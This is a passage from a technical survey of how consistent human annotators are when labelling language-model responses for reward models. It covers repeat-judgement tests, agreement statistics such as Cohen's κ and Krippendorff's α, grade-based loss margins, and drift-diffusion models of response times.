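|---|---|---|---|---|
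| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Taken at face value, these results imply that the gap between responses, measured in noise scales, is about twice as large for "much better" pairs as for "slightly better" ones. But the sample is very small. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 57% to 78%, which is consistent with any p from 0.68 to 0.87, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave all the answers. If participants were equally consistent on both groups of pairs, a difference as large as the observed one would still arise about one time in six. Participants answering the "slightly better" pairs at random could easily have given the same answer twice on 17 of 29.

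Even a reliable difference between the groups would not show that "much better" pairs have larger reward gaps. Suppose every pair has the same gap, with p = 0.80, and a participant says "much better" whenever the difference she feels at that moment (the gap plus noise) passes a cut-off. Larger felt differences are more often in the right direction, so if 61% of first answers pass the cut-off, as in the test, the "much better" answers would be right 89% of the time and the "slightly better" ones 66%. Repeat agreement would then be 73% and 60%, very close to the observed rates.

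The estimate of p may be too low, because some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. A participant who switched to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. If half of the mismatches were ties, the same response won 81% of the repeats that had a winner, and p would be about 0.89. Or the estimate may be too high, because participants may have remembered their answers, especially as the queries were their own. If they repeated a fifth of their answers from memory, the rest matched only 60% of the time, and p would be about 0.72. An automatic screen chose the pairs, keeping the 15 of each participant's 100 candidates with the most substantial differences. Annotators may be less consistent on unscreened pairs.

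The researchers dropped the "slightly better" labels as too inconsistent and tested their reward model on 291 "much better" labels. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which they describe as approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%. But repeat agreement is the wrong ceiling, because it compares two noisy answers, whereas a perfect model's predictions have no noise. If participants give their more likely answer with probability p = 0.85 on every pair, a perfect model matches 85% of the labels. The ceiling would be as low as 73.9% only if participants were certain about 48% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The model's accuracy could therefore rise by up to 12 percentage points.

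### Scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains people's scores for language-model responses on a 100-point scale. For the other, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They over-sampled borderline cases, aiming to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

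Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used a model that converts sentences into vectors to find prompts with similar meanings, and compared each annotator's scores for them. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's scores. But if those differences follow a bell curve, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, however small that standard deviation is.

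The PluriHarms figure also counts a good deal of sound judgement as inconsistency. All 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves regard only three of these pairs as equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected annotators to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asks for more graphic detail about cruelty to an animal. Their breakdown of the results implies that in at least 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator put the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as she should have. (This follows the definitions in the appendix. The main text gives different ones, which do not fit the average ratings.)

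On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The two versions had average ratings of 80 and 65, so not all of this variation is random. Some of it comes from wording that affects most annotators the same way, which is a different problem from one annotator rating identical text inconsistently.

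In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs, although a few very consistent annotators with many pairs could also produce the gap. A robustness check in the appendix found that 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, which is close to the median. An earlier draft also reported that 26.6% of PRISM annotators had at least one inconsistent pair. If that share refers to the set of 683 pairs, the median there would be zero.

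The larger set may hardly measure inconsistency. The researchers compute similarity from the prompts, so a pair can contain two different responses to the same prompt, and a good answer and a bad answer to the same question ought to get different scores. If many pairs are like this, it would explain why the inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the researchers include loosely related prompts or only identical ones.

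### Forty-four identical items

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 have identical prompts, but only 65 also have identical responses. In 44 of those, the response came from the same model both times. Ghafouri and colleagues studied these 44 closely, because differences in the text cannot explain them. The scores are between 15 and 90 points apart, and 35 on average. They sorted the cases by probable cause, using two ideas from survey and decision research, non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them) and preferences constructed on the spot:

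| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, so much of the pattern comes from the method.

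The 44 cases also cannot show how common such swings are, as the researchers acknowledge, because they selected pairs that were at least 15 points apart. The other 547 PRISM pairs were closer than that. If all of those were also identical items, the inconsistency rate for identical items would be only 7%. If none were, the data contain no consistent identical items for comparison. The filters also match the prompt, the response and the model, but not the rest of the conversation, which may justify different scores. For example, "You're welcome" may deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad advice.

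Scores can also change without a change in preference. Suppose an annotator gives two responses 60 and 40 on Monday, then 85 and 65 on Thursday because she is scoring more generously. Both scores have moved by 25 points and count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, yet she prefers the same response by the same margin. If her scores instead go from 60 and 58 to 57 and 59, neither counts as inconsistent, but her preference has reversed. These results therefore do not give a flip rate for pairwise labels.

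Non-attitudes may also do less damage in pairwise data than the name suggests. If an annotator has no preference between two greetings, the reward gap between them is near zero, and the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that she will choose at random. Her labels waste money, but they distort the rewards only if her arbitrary choices systematically favour something, such as the response on the left.

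### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated the PluriHarms prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the others did. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If this pattern reflects unstable judgement, collecting more labels will not correct the average, because unreliable annotators will keep lowering it.

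However, the study measures inconsistency by how much an annotator's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, and not by comparing her scores on repeats or even on similar prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers divided the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected for the same number of her scores picked at random. They treat a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences.

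An annotator who would repeat every score exactly if asked again can still have a high ratio. Suppose two such annotators rate ten prompts, of which five concern self-harm, in rising order of severity, and five are harmless questions about other subjects. The strict annotator gives 100 to all five self-harm prompts and 0 to the rest. His scores within the theme do not vary, so his ratio is zero, and his average rating is 50. The permissive annotator gives 100 only to the two most severe prompts and 0 to everything else. Her ratio is about 1.7 and her average rating is 20, so she looks inconsistent even though she is not. Some or all of the correlation in PluriHarms could arise this way, and a test in which annotators rate the same prompts again would settle whether it does.

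According to the abstract, filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The details in the paper support smaller numbers. The average ratings of the two halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To assign labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them had scored the prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, the two counts make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the headline figure of 18.6%.

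Dropping a random half of the annotators would also flip some labels, but the appendix does not report how many. If the share of annotators who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a random half would give a different majority on about 6 of the 150 prompts. The number should be higher in a dataset built around borderline prompts, so a good part of the 17 flips may have nothing to do with inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

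### How Ghafouri and colleagues answer objections

One objection is that a richer noise model, such as one with a separate scale for each annotator, could account for all these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment, because an answer with no preference behind it contains no information about values, while one that depends on the wording is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. The argument is good where the wording has a systematic effect, because no choice of noise scale can represent that effect. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to a bias towards permissive ratings, but the evidence for that bias is the variance ratio.

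They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and because they vary with content and wording. Someone who passes a check can still give a careless score a few minutes later, though. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting suggest carelessness at least as much as the lack of an opinion. The cause may not matter much for a noise model, since careless clicks and absent preferences both produce labels that are close to random.

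They argue that averaging over many labels may not remove errors that depend on the conditions under which a question is asked, contrary to what some expect. They concede that many judgements probably do rest on stable preferences, particularly those between responses of clearly different quality, and that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets.

### Which judgements repeat well

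Annotators' scores can change little when they judge the same language-model responses again. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate on a five-point scale how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each annotator saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two responses in the opposite order. The two scores matched exactly in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never differed by more than one point.

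These scores look much more stable than those in PRISM and PluriHarms, but the scale explains part of the difference. A one-point move on a five-point scale is equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point scale, which would break the 15-point rule. By that standard, 21% to 33% of these repeats were inconsistent, compared with 29% for the equivalent prompts in PluriHarms. The clearer difference is that nobody moved from one end of the scale to the other, although with 24 repeats per question, the true rate of moves larger than one point could still be as high as 12%. Annotators also saw the repeats in the same sitting, among about 40 items, so they may have remembered their first scores. Judging similarity is also probably easier than judging quality, which can require weighing accuracy against tone or length.

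Repeat agreement can depend on the kind of judgement, even when the person, the text and the interval stay the same. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert annotated each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between runs. Shvets measured repeat agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments begin, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had devised the scheme, so unfamiliar categories cannot explain the low agreement on functions. The changes were not arbitrary either, since in two of the myths the runs went through much the same functions but often started them one step earlier or later.

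When two options are chosen equally often, κ equals 2a − 1, so κ for the three-day test on chatbot responses is 0.36 overall, 0.48 for "much better" answers and 0.17 for "slightly better" ones. Values of κ from such different tasks are only roughly comparable, but by this measure slight preferences between chatbot responses were no more repeatable than the expert's labels for the myths.

The studies suggest that people repeat a judgement more reliably when it concerns something visible in the text than when it requires interpretation. The evidence that people repeat judgements about large differences more reliably than judgements about small ones comes mainly from the gambling experiments, since the test on chatbot responses is too small to establish it. Ratings also look stable when they are near the end of a scale. In PluriHarms, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs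 had average ratings of about 6 out of 100, and 89% of annotators gave the two questions scores within 15 points of each other. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, with averages near 49, the figure was 63%. Scores near zero have little room to move down, so some of this stability is due to the scale rather than the annotators.

Shvets proposes treating very stable labels as a sign that a supposedly human annotator used a language model, because models repeated their labels for the myths much more consistently (κ between 0.50 and 0.85) than the expert did. One expert is weak evidence for such a rule, particularly as the models repeated the task almost at once and the expert waited for weeks or months. A better experiment would give the same pairs to the same annotators after an hour, a week and a month. Agreement should fall early and then level off if people mostly repeat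 answers they remember, but keep falling if their preferences drift.

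## Agreement between annotators in preference datasets

Few researchers ask the same annotator about a pair twice, but many report how often different annotators agree. In most studies of preferences between language-model outputs since 2020, annotators agree 60% to 80% of the time. Agreement between people depends on how much each person wavers, how much their tastes differ, and which pairs the developer chose to have labelled more than once, so the disagreement rate does not measure label noise alone.

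### Percentages and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who guess between two responses will agree half the time. If two annotators each label a random 95% of responses harmless, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average.

Cohen's κ removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

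where chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If the two annotators in the example agree on 93% of responses, κ is only 0.26. Krippendorff's α is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. It can handle several annotators, missing labels and graded scales, on which a large difference can count for more than a small one. For choices between two equally common answers, α, like κ, is about 2a − 1, so an agreement rate a of 70% becomes 0.40.

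Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing studies. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four texts. Two labellers agreed 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a task about positive sentiment. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement, so κ for the summaries is 0.28, the same as for 64% agreement in a two-way choice.

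### The figures from 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired freelance labellers to choose the better of two summaries. The labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the main evaluations. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73%, though the margins of error overlap.

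The agreement rate depended strongly on which summaries people compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from an earlier model and the other from a human. If all pairs within a group had the same reward gap, these rates would imply gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1 times the noise scale. A developer can therefore raise agreement with the same annotators by choosing easier pairs.

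*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A separate group of annotators who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The test selected partly for agreement with the researchers, but there is no sign that the annotators it selected agreed more with each other.

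*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. The comparable figures from Stiennon and colleagues are 73% to 77%. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

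### Recent datasets

Later studies cover a wider range of judgements. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students chose between answers to Chinese prompts. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six people compared full records of an AI agent dealing with a customer, judging one criterion at a time, such as friendliness. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well single responses supported the user's agency. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the individual labels behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

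| Study | Judgement | Judges per item | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Better of two answers, or a tie | 3 | Agreement | 77–80% |
| Chang and colleagues | Better of two agent records | 3 | Agreement | 67.6% |
| | | | Krippendorff's α | 0.35 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Assessment of one response | about 5 | α, one person against the mean of the others | 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better of two responses, with strength | 4 | Weighted κ | 0.27 |
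| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Scores for two responses | 3–5 | Weighted κ | 0.39 |

The weighted κ weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. The weighted values are therefore not directly comparable with the others. The two percentages are not directly comparable either, because the doctoral students could declare a tie. If they chose A and B about equally often, κ for their answers is between 0.57 and 0.68, depending on how often they chose "tie".

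Agreement also depends on the criterion. The student annotators in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave an overall verdict. An overall verdict requires weighing one quality against the other, and people may disagree about the weights or apply them inconsistently.

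Screening out careless people does not eliminate disagreement. *HREF* (2024) accepted only annotators who judged at least nine of ten obvious pairs correctly. On ordinary pairs, the average agreement between one annotator and the others was still only about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task.

A language model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. GPT-4 matched the three doctoral students on 79% to 89% of pairs. A judge can do this without special insight into preferences by always giving the majority answer.

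### Wavering people or divided people

An agreement rate of 68% between two people, almost exactly what Chang and colleagues found, can come from two very different populations. In one, everyone chooses A with probability 0.8, so each person's choice can vary. In the other, 80% of people always choose A and the remaining 20% always choose B.

Only repeat judgements by the same person can separate them. Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses A. Then, for any pair of responses,

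repeat agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p_i across people.

| Population | Two people agree | One person repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| 90% prefer A, 10% prefer B, and each follows her preference 87.5% of the time | 68% | 78% |
| 80% always choose A, 20% always choose B | 68% | 100% |

These populations differ in whether the noise is bounded. When everyone chooses A 80% of the time, each person's reward gap is 1.39 noise scales. When each person always makes the same choice, each person's gap is infinite relative to their noise, which violates any limit of the form |δ|/s ≤ B. The pooled choice probability is 0.8 in every row, so the limit can still hold for a single reward function that describes the pooled labels, though it would fail in a model with a separate scale for each annotator.

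Even for pooled labels, an agreement rate of 73% shows only that, on average, between 16% and 27% of labels go against the majority view. That average is well below half, but some pairs could be near-ties and others almost unanimous. Three labels per pair are not enough to distinguish these cases reliably. Three annotators who choose by coin toss will all agree on a quarter of pairs, while three who each choose the better response 90% of the time will all agree on only 73%.

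Stiennon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about why annotators disagree. They found that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion should not easily remove fixed differences in taste. Much of the disagreement about summaries therefore probably arose because one person had missed something, although colleagues may also defer to each other.

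The judges in Chang and colleagues' study rated their own confidence, and when two judges both said they were certain, they still disagreed in 39 of 176 cases (22%). They may have understood the criterion differently, or misread a long record without realising it. Near-ties do not explain this disagreement well, because judges should feel unsure about them.

Some judges also agreed with each other more than others did. On the same 75 pairs, the three agreement rates within one panel were 81%, 71% and 65%. We would expect these rates if the judges chose the better answer 84%, 96% and 72% of the time and their errors were independent. But this is weak evidence that the judges differed in reliability, because the calculation fits three unknowns to only three rates. The third judge may have been perfectly consistent but had different standards.

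Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices and 72.4% of the training groups' choices. This small drop suggests that new annotators from the same pool give a similar mix of answers, but it does not show that individuals share the same preferences. If 80% of every group always chose A and 20% always chose B, the model would predict new annotators as well as it predicted those in the training groups.

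When annotators judged chatbot responses and other language tasks a second time, they agreed with their earlier judgements roughly 68% to 75% of the time, which is close to the rates of agreement between different people. The two sets of rates come from very different annotators and texts, so the comparison is only a reason to measure both kinds of agreement with the same annotators and texts. If the rates were still close, this would suggest that nearly all of the disagreement comes from individuals judging inconsistently.

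### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotator error. They looked at pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one had a strong preference. These "diverging" pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples of them by hand and assigned each one or more likely causes:

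| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

(The table leaves out two rarer causes, disagreements about a model's abilities and about whether it should refuse at all.)

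Factors such as length, complexity or unclear prompts reportedly influence more than 75% of disagreements. This fits the table, where errors in a response appear in at most 24% of cases. However, the samples contained only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers agreed moderately well about the causes, with κ just under 0.6.

This is good evidence that the disagreements are not just careless clicks, but much weaker evidence that they are stable. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask annotators to explain their choices. Responses may also differ in length or format when annotators agree, and the study does not report how often this happens. The annotators did not judge the pairs again, so a person who sometimes wants detail and sometimes brevity would produce the same pattern as two people with fixed, opposite tastes.

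The number of diverging pairs could also be the result of ordinary noise. If every annotator had an 88% chance of choosing the better response in each pair, four annotators would disagree on 40% of pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Noise could also produce this, for example if each annotator independently had a 25% chance of strongly preferring A and a 5% chance of strongly preferring B.

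Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, annotators should disagree most when the gap between two responses' rewards is small. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps predicted the pairs on which annotators diverged, using a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so small gaps did not usefully predict disagreement.

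One reason may be that developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. If each annotator chooses A with probability 0.8, a majority vote of three chooses A with probability 0.896, which raises the apparent gap from 1.39 noise scales to 2.15. If some pairs have one label and others have a vote, the effective noise scale differs between them even when the annotators are equally consistent. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because training on every individual label did not improve the scores.

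The researchers then trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, which lets dispersion differ between responses, as in Thurstone's full law. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as before. The variance therefore adds a little information about disagreement that a single reward lacks. However, it cannot distinguish a response that people disagree about from one that each person judges inconsistently.

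### Reproducible averages, unpredictable labels

Voting removes some of the disagreement. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, had chosen the better summary 83% of the time on every pair, agreement would have risen to 78%. It would have risen by the same amount if each person's preferences were fixed and 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair. If people had instead been certain about some pairs and chosen at random on the rest, voting would not have raised agreement.

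Averages over hundreds of judgements can be very stable. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked where people would like to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They placed the same advertisement at the front, early, late or at the end, and 12 annotators compared the versions in pairs. The annotators answered six questions about each of the six pairs of positions, in 258 conversations, with and without a "Sponsored" label. This gave 18,576 judgements, one for each question about each pair.

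To test reliability, the researchers randomly split the conversations into two halves and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each, with extra terms for ties and presentation order. Each fit gives four position scores that sum to one. They calculated the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, then applied the Spearman-Brown correction, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which estimates the correlation if each half were as large as the full dataset. They repeated this for 100 random splits. For overall preference, the corrected reliability was 0.975 with the sponsorship label and 0.966 without it. Without the correction, the correlations would be about 0.95 and 0.93.

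These figures describe the reliability of four averages, and individual labels can be far less predictable. Without the sponsorship label, front placement scored 0.132, late 0.352 and end 0.281. The scores sum to 1, so early placement scored 0.235. Under the fitted model, ignoring ties and order effects, late placement beats front placement 73% of the time but end placement only 56% of the time. If choices depended only on position, two independent judgements of the same pair would agree 54% of the time on average. Each half of the data still gives nearly the same scores because it contains 774 judgements of overall preference.

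Individual labels were difficult to predict. Across all six questions, the best model Ai and colleagues tested, trained on part of the data, correctly predicted 50.5% of held-out labels with the sponsorship label and 55.8% without it. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. Some of the errors may be due to the model rather than the annotators.

The high reliability is evidence that average preferences are stable for this group and this interface. The researchers split the data by conversation, so the same 12 students and academics could contribute to both halves. If several of them had unusual tastes, those tastes would affect both halves and could raise the correlation. Testing whether the averages hold for other people would require splitting the data by annotator. The averages also depend on what annotators see, since adding the sponsorship label moved the favourite position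 from late in the answer to the end.

Stiennon and colleagues checked stability over time in a similar way. They included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and the rate at which labellers preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against a drift in the group's average standards, but individual labellers could still have changed in opposite directions.

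Reward models rely on averages of this kind because most training pairs get only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label to cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did so to limit costs. A single label can't distinguish a pair in which 55% of people would prefer A from one in which 99% would. A reward model can distinguish them only by learning from similar pairs, so its estimate of the gap depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

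## Ratings and response times as measures of preference strength

Developers can also try to measure preference strength directly, by asking for a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", or by recording how long the annotator took to decide. Either can reveal something about strength from one judgement, but only if a given grade or response time means much the same thing across pairs and people.

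### Turning grades into rewards

Let g be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The ordinary loss is −log σ(g). Developers can bring in grades in two ways:

margin: −log σ(g − m), weight: −w·log σ(g),

where m or w is larger for stronger grades. With a margin, the model has to score the chosen response further ahead before the loss becomes small.

Suppose 80% of annotators pick A and every label on the pair carries the same margin, m. The reward gap that minimizes the loss is 1.39 without a margin, 2.15 with m = 1 and 4.10 with m = 3. The labels are the same in all three cases, so a developer who translates "much better" into a number is also deciding how large the gap should be.

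If 80% of annotators pick A and every label on the pair has the same weight, the best gap stays at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The weight then matters only when the network cannot fit all pairs equally well. But if the 80% say A is "much better", with a weight of 2, and the others say B is "slightly better", with a weight of 1, the best gap rises to ln(1.6/0.2), or 2.08.

Meta used margins based on annotators' grades to train the reward models behind Llama 2 in 2023, then dropped them for Llama 3 in 2024 because they helped less as the dataset grew. The adaptive loss of Hong and colleagues also varies between pairs, but its scale depends on the model's own scores instead of grades. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about what grades mean. It uses only their order, so that a "clear" preference ranks above a "slight" one from the same annotator.

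### What "much better" means

There is little good evidence that stronger preference ratings go with higher agreement. The three-day test on chatbot responses was too small to settle the question, and for some pairs in MultiPref, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

Suppose again that an annotator says "much better" when the difference she feels, noise included, passes a cut-off. Grades can then distinguish pairs that have the same choice rates. For example, annotators pick A 73% of the time both in a pair with δ = 1 and s = 1 and in a pair with δ = 3 and s = 3. With a cut-off of 2, they call A "much better" 27% of the time in the first pair and 58% in the second. They also call B "much better" more often in the second pair, 16% of the time compared with 5%.

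This works only if the cut-off stays the same. Two annotators who both have δ = 1 and s = 1 but use cut-offs of 0.5 and 3 will call A "much better" 62% and 12% of the time. A developer who pools their grades would mistake a difference in how they use the label for a difference in preference. Kaufmann and colleagues compare grades only within one annotator for this reason, although that does not help if her cut-off changes during a long session. Measuring how much cut-offs vary would require many people to grade the same pairs more than once.

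### The drift-diffusion model

Response times take almost no effort to collect, and psychologists connect them to choices with a standard model, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, an annotator who has finished reading starts with no evidence either way. Evidence then accumulates at an average rate equal to the reward gap δ, with random fluctuations. She picks A when the total reaches a threshold +a, and B when it reaches −a. The smaller the gap, the longer the total takes on average to reach a threshold, and the more often it reaches the wrong one.

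Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for fluctuations of standard size:

P(A beats B) = σ(2aδ), average time = a·tanh(aδ)/δ,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. For a tie, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2a), so the noise scale depends on how much evidence a person waits for. A fixed s then requires everyone to be equally cautious on every pair.

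| Gap δ | Picks A, a = 1 | Average time | Picks A, a = 2 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

Choices and times together are more useful than either alone. At the moment of decision the evidence is +a or −a, so its average is a times the difference between the two choice probabilities. That average must also equal the rate δ times the average time. Hence

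δ/a = (P(A) − P(B)) / average time.

This ratio does not depend on the size of the fluctuations, so it is useful when some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose a = 1 and two pairs both have a gap of 1, but the fluctuations have twice the usual standard deviation on the second pair. Annotators then pick A 62% of the time on the second pair, compared with 88% on the first, and take 0.24 units of time on average, compared with 0.76. Choice frequency alone makes the second gap look smaller and speed alone makes it look larger, but the ratio is 1 for both pairs.

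### Caution, reading and tiredness

A cautious annotator (threshold a = 2) with a preference gap of δ = 2 takes about as long to choose as a less cautious one (a = 1) facing a tie. The ratio does not solve this problem, because it gives δ/a rather than δ. If the fluctuations are equally large for everyone, choice frequencies also give aδ, so an analyst can solve for both a and δ. But multiplying the rewards, thresholds and fluctuations by the same number changes neither choices nor times, so response times do not provide a common unit for comparing people.

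Reading time is probably a bigger obstacle for language models. Suppose one unit of time is 10 seconds and a = 1. A pair with a gap of 1 then takes 7.6 seconds to decide, and a pair with a gap of 2 takes 4.8. If the first pair takes 40 seconds to read and the second takes 80, the ratio calculated from total times is 0.16 for the first and 0.11 for the second, so the stronger preference appears weaker. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time before deliberation as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

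Tiredness may slow an annotator's reading or make her settle for less evidence. It may also halve the rate at which she gathers evidence. A preference gap of 1 would then produce exactly the same choices and response times as a gap of 0.5 would if she were rested, so no analysis of that session alone could distinguish a tired annotator from a rested one with weaker preferences.

### Preferences without a noise distribution

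The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how much an analyst can learn from response times without such an assumption. Without one, the analyst can learn nothing from choice frequencies alone, not even which of two options has the higher average utility.

The 2018 working-paper version illustrates this with a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and she takes the sure payment 60% of the time. She favours the sure payment by at most 0.83 units of utility but can favour the gamble by as much as 2.31. On average, the gamble is better by about 0.05 units. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models do, would conclude from her choices that the sure payment is better on average.

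To recover preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a person decides faster when the difference she feels at that moment, noise included, is larger. The analyst does not need to know how much faster. If p is the probability of choosing A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices made by time t, then A has at least as high an average utility as B whenever

p·F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_B(t) for every t.

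By any given response time, A must have been chosen at least as often as B. For example, if A wins 60% of all decisions and 20% of the A choices come within ten seconds, at most 30% of the B choices can come that early.

The proof is short. Decisions made by time t are those in which the felt difference exceeded some size w. The condition therefore means that, for every w, differences larger than w favour A at least as often as they favour B. Adding up the gap between these two frequencies over all w gives the average difference, so the average cannot be negative.

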